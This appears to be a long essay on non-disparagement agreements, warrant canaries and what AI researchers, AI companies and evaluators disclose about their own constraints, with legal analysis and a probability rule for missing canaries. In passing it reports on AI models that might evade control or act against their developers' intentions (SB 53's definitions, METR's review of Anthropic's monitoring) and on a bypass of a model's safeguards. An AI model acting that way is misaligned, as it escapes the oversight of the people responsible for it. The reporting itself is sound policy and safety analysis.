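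In the Anthropic dispute, Habryka made a specific allegation, one signatory confirmed it, and within days the company lifted the secrecy for everyone. Again, no spreadsheet was needed, partly because Anthropic cared what LessWrong readers thought of it.

### What has happened since

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Five senators then asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. AIWI found no public sign that the commission had acted on the complaint.

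A case outside AI research suggests that the risk of bad publicity gives former staff little protection against enforcement of these agreements, although several people in the 2024 discussion found it reassuring. An arbitrator issued a preliminary order barring Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from disparaging the company, now called Meta, or promoting her critical memoir about it. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that in August 2026 she asked a federal judge in California to throw the order out. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a payout of $780,000. OpenAI's release also provided for arbitration and let the arbitrator issue injunctions.

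In early November 2026 the Washington Post reported a new dispute at Google DeepMind in London. Staff said a broad non-disparagement agreement prevented them from telling the public what they knew about the risks of AI. According to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, most of them had signed it when they were hired. Dozens had discussed the clause in an internal group, where some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One employee told the newspaper that management's real aim was to intimidate staff.

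The restriction had no end date in older contracts, so it could continue after an employee left. Google replied that in new contracts the restriction ends with employment, as Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) reported. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) adds that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees. The researchers want Google to change the old contracts as well.

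Google's assurance is similar to the OpenAI emails that stated only an intention not to enforce. It may be sincere, but it doesn't change the signed contracts, and future management could decide to enforce them. It also doesn't help people who still work at DeepMind. Barnes's account suggests that some former employees will keep observing the clause anyway because they want a reputation for keeping their word.

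A list like the one for OpenAI would have to record different information for DeepMind. The clause is now public, and most of the London staff have reportedly signed it, so readers can assume by default that a former employee did too. It would be more useful to record who has obtained a written release from Google, and whether that release covers all criticism or, like Anthropic's general waiver, only safety concerns.

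## What a researcher bound by contract may say, and how to word it

The First Amendment argument for company canaries gives little protection to people bound by private contracts, such as those that former OpenAI and Anthropic staff signed, because the amendment limits what the state may do. An employer may offer money for silence, and a court will often enforce the agreement.

*Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) shows how little the Constitution helps someone who has promised not to speak. Two Minnesota newspapers promised not to name Dan Cohen, who was working for a Republican campaign, as a source. They named him anyway, and he lost his job. The newspapers argued that the First Amendment protected their right to print the truth. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, partly because the newspapers had accepted the restriction themselves when they made the promise. A researcher who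 signs a non-disparagement agreement similarly accepts a restriction on what they can say.

A private contract can also require speech. Companies pay athletes to praise their shoes, and legal settlements sometimes include an apology drafted by lawyers. An employer could in principle pay a researcher to keep a canary online. If the canary had become false, a court might refuse to enforce that term as contrary to public policy, because enforcing it would help deceive readers. But the researcher would have to win that argument before a judge or arbitrator, without the strong presumption against compelled speech that a company can invoke against the government.

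### Letting a personal canary lapse

If a researcher's website states that she is under no secret agreement and she then signs one, she may need to let the statement lapse. If the contract only forbids her to criticise the company or disclose the terms, she has a fair defence for doing so, because she never promised to keep publishing the statement. The employer would have to persuade an arbitrator that her silence was a disclosure, and bringing the case would risk confirming that the agreement exists. Courts also tend to read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

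Her defence is weaker if the contract forbids "indirect" disclosure, as OpenAI's did. Deleting a page after telling readers what its deletion would mean looks a lot like an indirect disclosure. She would be safer taking the page down before she signs the contract, provided she has not already agreed to keep the negotiations confidential. Giving the statement an expiry date is safer still, as it is for a company canary.

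An employer that expects canaries can counter them in the contract, which could require the researcher to leave existing statements online and renew them on schedule. It could also define a removal, a lapse or a refusal to answer as a breach, and set the sum she would owe for each.

The most effective clause would probably forbid a researcher to confirm or deny that she has any agreement with the company. If every new employee signed it on their first day, nobody there could publish an honest canary, much as Australian phone companies may not say that they have received no journalist information warrant. An arbitrator would have less reason to strike down this clause than one requiring false statements. But the company would struggle to keep it secret among hundreds of staff, and once it leaked, readers would know that anyone who worked there might be bound.

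### Laws that limit these contracts

Several laws restrict what an employer can put in such a contract or enforce. They differ in whom they protect and in whether they let the employee speak to the public or only to the authorities.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may say, and to whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Government Code 12964.5 | Employees and former employees | Information about unlawful acts in the workplace, to anyone | In force |
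| *McLaren Macomb* | Non-supervisory employees in the US private sector | Speech about pay and working conditions, including to the public | Apparently still binding, but likely to fall |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Reports of possible securities violations, to the SEC | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Certain safety staff at developers of the largest models | Reports of catastrophic risks or breaches of the state's AI transparency law, internally or to the authorities | In force, but Congress may override it |
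| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Reports of federal violations or substantial dangers, internally or to the authorities | Still a bill |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Reports of breaches of the AI Act, and in some cases public disclosure | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |

California's section 12964.5 is unusual in not limiting whom the employee may tell. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 12964.5*, an exit agreement may not prohibit people from disclosing information about workplace acts that are unlawful or that they reasonably believe are unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that restricts disclosures about workplace conditions must include a sentence preserving this right. Clauses that break these rules are unenforceable. Someone whose agreement lacks the sentence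 can therefore argue that the whole clause is unenforceable, even where it bars criticism of lawful conduct. However, a court might strike out only the part that covers unlawful acts.

The employer must also allow a reasonable time, at least five business days, to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would just have met that minimum, except in a week with a public holiday. The section still lets employers keep the amount of a severance payment secret and protect confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. It does not help a researcher who thinks the company is behaving legally but recklessly.

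In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law, ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance pay in exchange for a broad promise of silence. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) describes the agreement's terms, which resemble OpenAI's. They barred employees from making statements that might "harm the image" of the employer, its affiliates or their staff, and from disclosing the agreement to anyone except a spouse or professional adviser.

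The decision rests on employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions. Thompson Coburn (2026), a law firm, notes that this right extends to workplaces without a union but not to supervisors, so a research lead who manages a team may have no protection. A complaint about exhausting hours is clearly about working conditions, but a warning that a model could help terrorists is mainly about danger to the public, so it may not be protected either. Employees who say they had too little time to test a model before its release are talking about both, and might persuade the Board that the law protects them.

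After the decision, the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, advised that an employer could still prohibit "maliciously untrue" statements, meaning those the speaker knew were false or made with reckless disregard for whether they were true. A clause limited to such statements would still allow honest criticism. Her successor withdrew the advice in February 2025.

The decision has lasted longer than many employers expected. In April 2026 the Board unanimously applied it against Prime Communications, though two of the three members said they would be open to reconsidering it (NLRB, 2026). They lacked the third vote needed to overrule it. The Board has since gained a 3–1 Republican majority, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

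In her 2026 memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, lists *McLaren Macomb* first among the precedents she has asked the Board to overturn. She also tells regional offices to keep prosecuting companies under existing law until the Board changes it. She has chosen Valley Radiology as the case for overturning the decision. A judge ruled against the employer in that case in March, according to CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026). The Board's new majority reversed its first precedent in September, in a case about workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *McLaren Macomb* seems to have survived so far, but relying on it would be risky for a researcher deciding whether to sign a lifelong promise.

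SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers both private and listed companies. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid an $18 million penalty over agreements that discouraged clients from approaching the SEC. A researcher who believes that a company lied to investors about its safety testing can report this to the commission regardless of their exit agreement, but the rule does not cover telling a newspaper the same thing.

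### California's AI law and its possible replacements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, these companies may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI transparency law. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists, outside researchers or the public.

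The definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* are narrow. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The wording leaves unclear whether someone who has left the company qualifies. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

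Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Outside evaluators are not covered either, although AI companies often rely on them for safety testing. A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with over $500 million in annual revenue. The employee's lawsuit is a better deterrent, because the court can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case is pending.

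SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Any employee who reasonably believes their company has done so can report it as a violation of state law. LawAI calls this the first protection for employees who correct such statements. The protection resembles Christiano's idea of letting employees attach caveats to a company's public commitments, except that only the authorities would see the correction.

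Congress might override the state law. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would displace state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but it includes its own whistleblower protections. Section 12964.5 would be harder to displace this way because it applies to employers in general.

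Trahan and Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked OpenAI in August 2024 about its non-disparagement clauses and whether the federal government needed to intervene (Orrick, *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses*, 2024).

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

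The bill would protect internal reports and reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. It would cover former employees, and companies could not use a contract to make people waive their rights. But its protection against NDA enforcement would begin only after someone had made a protected report. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the bill should also forbid companies from discouraging reports before they are made, as the SEC rule does, and should explicitly mention non-disparagement agreements.

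They also object that the bill protects reports of dangers that are not federal violations only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. A company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection. An employee who suffered retaliation could recover double back pay, but the bill does not mention equity, which is what OpenAI threatened to take.

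A 2019 EU directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, the directive extends to family members, which would matter to couples who both work in AI. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. People may go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They may do so at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A contract cannot waive these rights, but a researcher employed in California would find them hard to use.

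DeepMind staff in London have to rely on British law, which makes a contract term void to the extent that it prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure can be about danger to someone's health or safety, but the conditions for telling the press are much stricter than for telling a regulator.

### What remains unprotected

Suppose a former researcher in California wants to make four public statements about the company. Section 12964.5 would protect the statement that a manager harassed a colleague, and *McLaren Macomb* would probably protect the statement that the safety team worked exhausting hours. The third statement is that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 might let a current member of the safety team report this, but only internally or to the authorities. None of the rules would clearly protect the fourth statement, that the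 company's safety plan is poor and its chief executive is not the right person to carry it out.

That last kind of criticism is the main thing non-disparagement agreements suppress, and what readers most want from former staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the signatories of the 2024 open letter on the right to warn similarly complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. Lawmakers have since protected some reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, but mainly those made to officials. A researcher who wants to voice ordinary criticism has to refuse to sign the agreement, obtain a release from it or rely on contract law.

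### Was the OpenAI agreement enforceable?

The best argument against the OpenAI agreement is that it lacked consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in return for what it gets. A contract generally needs consideration from both sides. OpenAI arguably gave departing staff nothing new in return for a lifelong promise, because it only let them keep what they had already earned.

OpenAI could reply that employees agreed to the condition when they joined, because their joining papers made the equity depend on signing a "general release". But few people would expect that phrase to include a secret promise never to criticise the company. A departing employee might have met the condition by sending an ordinary release drafted by a lawyer instead. There is no public record of anyone trying this, and the argument would fail if the joining papers defined "general release" more broadly.

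Employees could also have argued that they signed under improper pressure, given the short deadline and the sums at stake, or that OpenAI had misled them about the equity when it hired them. *McLaren Macomb* and section 12964.5 offered further grounds, at least for some staff and some kinds of speech. Barnes reported that she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, though no court has ruled on it.

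The argument about consideration is much weaker where the employer gave something new, such as the extra pay in Anthropic's severance agreements. OpenAI's mutual agreements are probably among the hardest to challenge, because the company promised something in return.

An unenforceable clause can still deter people because they have to decide whether to speak before a court rules on it. Someone with $1.7 million in equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $85,000, plus legal fees, while the benefit of a critical blog post goes mostly to other people. A promise to keep the agreement secret adds to the deterrent, because former employees cannot compare their contracts, share the cost of a lawyer or learn that others have ignored the clause without consequences. If disputes go to private arbitration, one person's victory may not help others who signed the same clause.

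The company may not need to sue if it can shut a critic out of share sales, or if former staff, like Barnes, care about their reputation for keeping agreements.

If the worst outcome is that a court declines to enforce a doubtful clause, an employer has little to lose by including it. Rules that make it illegal even to offer the clause, such as *McLaren Macomb* and section 12964.5, deal with this better. Even then, the penalty may be small. The NLRB can order an employer to withdraw the clause but cannot fine the employer.

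### Choosing the words

Someone who is free to speak can help readers by saying so precisely, but they should first reread what they signed. One person who answered the 2024 list of former OpenAI staff wrote that they had never "to my knowledge" been under a non-disparagement agreement. That qualification is honest, but "I have checked my contracts" would be more useful, because people forget what was in their exit papers.

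The statement should name the organisations it covers. "I have no agreement with OpenAI" leaves out a current employer, a funder and any other AI company the writer has worked for. "No agreement with any AI company" is more informative, provided the writer has checked them all. Agreements may also protect people and businesses that are not parties to them. OpenAI's agreement covered its shareholders, so a former employee could have been free to criticise every other AI laboratory but not an investor in OpenAI.

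Each kind of obligation needs its own sentence, because readers will draw different conclusions from each. Besides any non-disparagement agreement or NDA, the writer should mention equity, which gives them a financial reason not to harm the company. They should also say whether the company controls when they can sell it. A non-solicitation agreement usually stops the writer from recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients. It rarely limits criticism, but it may matter if the writer is starting a rival organisation.

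A former OpenAI employee who answered the list covered most of this briefly. They said they had never been under a non-disparagement agreement, had never held vested equity in OpenAI, and were under a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Someone whom a company has released from a non-disparagement clause, but not from the duty to keep it secret, can usually write "I am not under any non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI" instead of "I am no longer bound". This tells readers what matters most now without revealing the past, because it is equally true of a person who never signed. If everyone else on a list writes "never", leaving the word out may still be a hint, so anyone who keeps such a list and wants people to answer safely should ask only about the present. "Never" is more informative for readers who are judging what somebody said, or failed to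 say, several years ago.

Every statement needs a date, because the writer might sign a new agreement the following week. A writer who promises to announce any new agreement may be unable to do so if that agreement is secret. Promising to renew the statement every six months makes it a canary, which carries the legal risks described above and may well cause a false alarm when the writer is too busy to renew it. Most people would do better to give an expiry date and say that they may not renew the statement. A writer with enough bargaining power could also pledge not to sign any agreement whose existence they must conceal, and then cite that public pledge when negotiating with an employer.

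### A true statement that misleads

Suppose a researcher leaves an invented company, Example AI, in March 2025 and joins a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company had made her sign a non-disparagement agreement but later released her in writing. Her new website states:

> I am not bound by any non-disparagement agreement with Example AI.

This is true, but while she worked there she saw one of its models fail an important safety test, and her NDA still forbids her to discuss the result. She also owns shares that she can sell only when Example AI arranges a sale. A journalist reads the website and asks her about the model. She replies, accurately, that the published evidence looks reassuring. The journalist concludes that a former insider who is free to criticise the company knows of nothing worse.

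Her statement has misled the journalist more than if she had published nothing. Without it, the journalist might have assumed that a former employee was holding something back. She could write this instead:

> **3 December 2026.** I worked at Example AI until March 2025. No agreement prevents me from using public information to criticise Example AI or any other AI company. A confidentiality agreement still prevents me from discussing what I learned inside Example AI, including test results, so my silence about its internal work does not imply approval. I own shares in Example AI and can sell them only when it arranges a sale. I have no non-solicitation agreement. I checked my contracts on 1 December. This statement expires on 30 June 2027, and I might not renew it.

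The sentence about silence is important because it blocks the journalist's inference without hinting at what the researcher saw. She should use the same sentence even if she saw nothing alarming. If only people with bad news included it, its presence would reveal the bad news, and her former employer could argue that she had broken the NDA.

The longer version also depends on her being allowed to mention the NDA. Many companies do not keep such agreements secret, but if hers forbids her to reveal its existence, she should ask for written permission before publishing. If the company refuses, she could write that her statement covers only non-disparagement agreements and that readers should draw no conclusion about other obligations. A careful reader will infer that something may be missing. If she thinks even that is too risky, she should publish no statement, because the short version would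 give readers a false impression that she could not correct.

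## What AI companies and their evaluators disclose about their own constraints

AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them also publish true statements that readers can easily misread. A company may count every police request for user data in its report but have no category there for a government request to stop a line of research. Readers can assess each statement by asking what it covers, who could contradict it, and whether anyone would notice if it disappeared.

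### Government requests for user data

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received two government requests for the content of users' conversations and supplied data in response to both. The two requests covered eight accounts. The company also received 20 requests for other information, such as names and email addresses, and supplied data in seven cases. Another seven requests were only to preserve data.

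The same report gives only a range for national security requests, stating that Anthropic received "0-99" national security letters and FISA orders in 2024. Anthropic publishes this figure once a year with a one-year delay, so a report on late 2025 contains no information about secret orders in 2025.

OpenAI received 75 content requests and 224 non-content requests in the same six months. It reported all its national security demands for that period as "0-249", which is more current than Anthropic's figure but less precise. Both companies were using the official reporting bands. By the first half of 2026, ordinary requests to OpenAI had risen to 146 for content and 620 for non-content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

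Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has recently switched from an exact figure to a band. Anthropic's second report gave "0-99" for 2023, and an unofficial copy of OpenAI's report for early 2024 has "0-249".

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | National security demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0–99 (for 2023) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0–99 (for 2024) |
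| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0–99 (for 2024) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 8 | 29 | 0–249 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 0–249 |

Anthropic reported exact zeros for ordinary requests in the first half of 2025, so readers could tell from the next report that requests had resumed. They can't use the national security line to detect a first order in this way.

Some companies do report that they received no national security requests. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, lists "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025. If Automattic replaced "None" with a range, readers would have the same reason for suspicion as they had with Pinterest.

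Anthropic and OpenAI's use of ranges is only slight evidence that either company has received a secret order. Their lawyers may have preferred the official format, or the companies may have wanted to avoid creating a canary by accident.

OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 appears to have no national security section, although earlier and later reports include one. An editing decision or a mistake is a more likely explanation than a national security order. The omission would be alarming if the missing line had been "none", but "0–249" would have remained true after a first order or even a hundredth, so no such order could have forced OpenAI to drop it.

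Outsiders can partly check the ordinary figures, because Anthropic promises to notify affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency, and a prosecutor may later cite the data in open court. Only the company and the government are likely to know the true national security figure, and the company may not be allowed to correct a misunderstanding about it.

No leading AI company appears to publish a true canary. Users of Venice, a smaller chatbot company, have asked for one on its feedback board, and Venice has marked the request "Backlog". The proposal includes a draft canary with monthly updates, a placeholder for a cryptographic signature and a promise to shut down rather than betray users. Even with the placeholder, someone who saw the draft reposted elsewhere could mistake it for a working canary. The promise to shut down is also risky, since a similar one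 at Riseup contributed to the rumours about its servers in 2016.

### The order that Anthropic announced

Besides requesting user data, governments can restrict who uses an AI company's models. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* explains that only selected companies could use Mythos 5, and that Fable 5, released that Tuesday, was a locked-down version of it.

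Anthropic announced the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and would have to disable both models for every customer to comply. The letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was too minor to justify recalling the model. It also objected that the government had not followed a transparent or fair process.

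This disclosure was unusually full, and much of it was easy to check. Customers could see that the models were no longer available, and the Commerce Department could have disputed Anthropic's account of the department's letter. Anthropic was withdrawing a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so it could hardly have kept quiet for long, and a canary would have added nothing.

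Anthropic's announcement begins with the letter, but Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, relaying a report by Axios, describes a demand made more than four hours earlier. According to an unnamed source, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and told it to roll the models back, citing a threat they did not explain.

Someone who relied on Anthropic's statement alone would not have known that the government had tried informal pressure first. This does not show that Anthropic was hiding the earlier demand. The source told Axios that "we immediately sought to understand" the threat, and so was probably speaking for the company. The statement concerned the legal directive, and a demand made before the letter may not have had the same force.

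AI companies sometimes do what the government asks without a legal order. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reported another case that same summer. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary process for AI companies to give the government access to their models. A company that counts only legal demands could leave out such requests, even if it complies with all of them.

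### The pause that the joint statement left out

The events of December were much harder for outsiders to see. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, and several technology companies warned that some important cryptography was weaker than previously believed. The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request.

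In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They did not mention a pause or a request for one.

On 6 December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google had also paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The same day, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them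 did.

The joint statement does not contradict these reports. It does not claim to list everything the government had asked for, and it acknowledges "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Readers therefore know that the companies discussed with the government what to leave out, but not whether the pause was one of those things or who wanted to omit it.

The companies wrote that "We test our models' cryptographic capabilities" to learn what the models can do before releasing them. This doesn't rule out a pause. Although the present tense might suggest that testing was continuing, the sentence describes a general practice, and a company could write it in good faith during a pause of several weeks. The companies were also tightening safeguards on their internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks, which would make sense with or without a pause.

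The omission is also not good evidence that a pause took place. Neither company had a habit of announcing when it started or stopped a line of research, so readers had no earlier statement to compare with this one. The joint statement was short and mainly about reassuring the public and urging a move to newer encryption, so it could have read much the same whether or not there had been a pause.

The lack of a denial deserves a little more weight. By 5 December, The New York Times had published a specific claim about both companies, which would have been easy to correct in a sentence if it were false. When Reuters asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to the joint statement and declined to say more, and Anthropic did not respond. This is still weak evidence, as Google's long refusal to answer questions about a British order showed. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to an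 admission on a podcast broadcast on 6 December, when he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw it.

Some kind of pause very likely occurred, judging mainly by the anonymous sources and Altman's remarks. It is much less clear why the companies did not announce it. Nobody has reported a gag order, and the joint statement is not enough to infer one. A request alone would have left the companies legally free to speak unless they had some other duty of secrecy. They might have stayed silent to keep the NSA's goodwill, or because they agreed that publicity would help attackers.

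Some people also read the statement as a protest. In it, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Reuters took the statement as a hint of tensions behind the scenes. That seems fair, since it would be odd to argue against slowing research if nobody had suggested it. But readers can't tell from the passage what the NSA asked for or whether the companies agreed.

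Google did not sign the joint statement, and Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that nobody had reported its pause before Reuters did. If the sources are right, Google had stopped work in an entire field for at least several days, and perhaps five weeks, before the public heard about it. The pause did not remove any product or interrupt any regular publication.

VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the companies' figures on user data, even if accurate, leave out some of the government's most important demands.

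The NSA is considering whether to require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. People who receive a US clearance sign a lifelong secrecy agreement with the government. A researcher could then truthfully declare that no agreement with an AI company stopped them from speaking, even though that secrecy agreement did.

### What employers publish about criticism

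An AI company could publish what its contracts forbid so that its staff don't have to make individual statements. The companies have published less than that, and mostly about reporting concerns to managers or the authorities rather than criticising the company in public.

AIWI reports the results of the AI Safety Index, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies. One measure in the January 2026 edition was whether a company had said publicly that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements could not stop employees from blowing the whistle on safety.

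| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | 0 |

Anthropic earned full marks with an explicit statement. The promise is valuable, but it covers only safety concerns, like the company's 2024 assurance to former staff.

Google's score shows the limits of this measure even more clearly. Ten months after the index appeared, Google DeepMind staff in London complained about their non-disparagement agreement. Both the score and the complaints may be accurate, because an employer can allow an employee to report to a regulator but still forbid them to give an interview.

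The five companies with zeros had not publicly disclosed any such protection, but their contracts do not necessarily forbid whistleblowing. Some companies may have good protections that only their staff can read about, and others may never have considered the question. A job applicant would still have reason to ask for the terms in writing.

At the time of that edition, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It published the policy in October 2024, saying it had "long had" it, and expanded the text in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI also has an anonymous reporting hotline, which it set up in April 2024, a month before the dispute over its exit agreements.

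AIWI found several weaknesses in OpenAI's policy. The ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that an employee couldn't enforce. OpenAI does not rule out using lawyer–client confidentiality to keep the results of an investigation secret. It is also unclear how independent the people who handle complaints are of the company's executives and its legal and personnel departments, which matters to an employee with a complaint about an executive.

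AIWI could examine OpenAI's policy closely because OpenAI had published it, so this criticism does not show that the policy was worse than those of OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic had shared some details of its policy and promised to publish the rest, but the other companies' policies were even harder to assess.

AIWI runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies to change this. Its supporters include Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Publication would let job applicants compare employers before signing anything, and let former staff look up their rights without asking the company and perhaps arousing suspicion. It would also help outsiders notice if a company quietly weakened its policy, as long as someone had kept the old version. The index already gives companies some reason not to weaken their policies, because one that withdrew a promise would risk a lower score in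 the next edition.

A published policy doesn't show how the company behaves. Employees who tried to use the policy are best placed to contradict it, but they may be bound by confidentiality. In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman how many employees had requested the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Any such requests would suggest that employees did not think they could go to the authorities freely, even if the policy said they could.

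### What evaluators can say about what they saw

Readers often rely on outside evaluators to check a company's claims about its models. But the company usually decides how much access an evaluator gets, and may attach conditions to it. An evaluator should therefore disclose whether it signed an NDA, who paid for the work, and whether the company could change or block the report.

In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

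This is a good example of a self-disclosure statement. Readers learn that OpenAI could have stopped the report, and that they should not assume the same of METR's earlier work. They do not learn whether OpenAI asked for any changes. The comparison with other reports applies only up to August 2025, so readers of later reports need to look for a new note. Without one, they can't be sure that the company had no right of approval, unless METR has promised to disclose such a right every time.

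METR has also said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Not taking payment removes the most obvious financial conflict, but AI companies still have the informal power that Barnes described in 2024. A statement about NDAs and funding would not reveal that an evaluator was worried about losing a company's cooperation.

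METR sounded fairly blunt in October 2026 when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

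METR also disclosed that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not see the examples, but they could lower their opinion of the monitoring accordingly. If METR had said only that some material was confidential, readers might have guessed that it contained technical secrets with no bearing on safety.

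Anthropic could dispute METR's description because its staff know what the examples contain, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it depends on the goodwill of companies like Anthropic and its overall conclusion was favourable to the company.

If another evaluator publishes a review without a remark of this kind, that does not necessarily mean the withheld evidence was harmless, because an NDA may forbid the evaluator to characterise confidential material at all. The evaluator can prevent this misunderstanding by agreeing with the company, before the work starts, that the review may always include one sentence on whether the withheld evidence made its conclusions more favourable, less favourable or neither. If the company refuses, the evaluator can say in the review that it was not free to comment on the effect of the withheld evidence.

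## How far to update on a statement, a removal or a silence

A missing canary is alarming only if canaries seldom go missing for reasons other than a secret order. If publishers often forget to renew them, most missing canaries will be false alarms, even if every company that receives a secret order takes its canary down. The same reasoning applies to a former employee who has not answered a list.

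### The rule for a missing canary

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *p* is the base rate: how common secret orders are among similar companies, before the reader looks at the canary.
- *r* is the chance that a company removes its canary after receiving an order.
- *f* is the chance that the canary lapses in the same period without an order.

The probability that a missing canary means an order is the share of all missing canaries that orders account for:

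P(order | removal) = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

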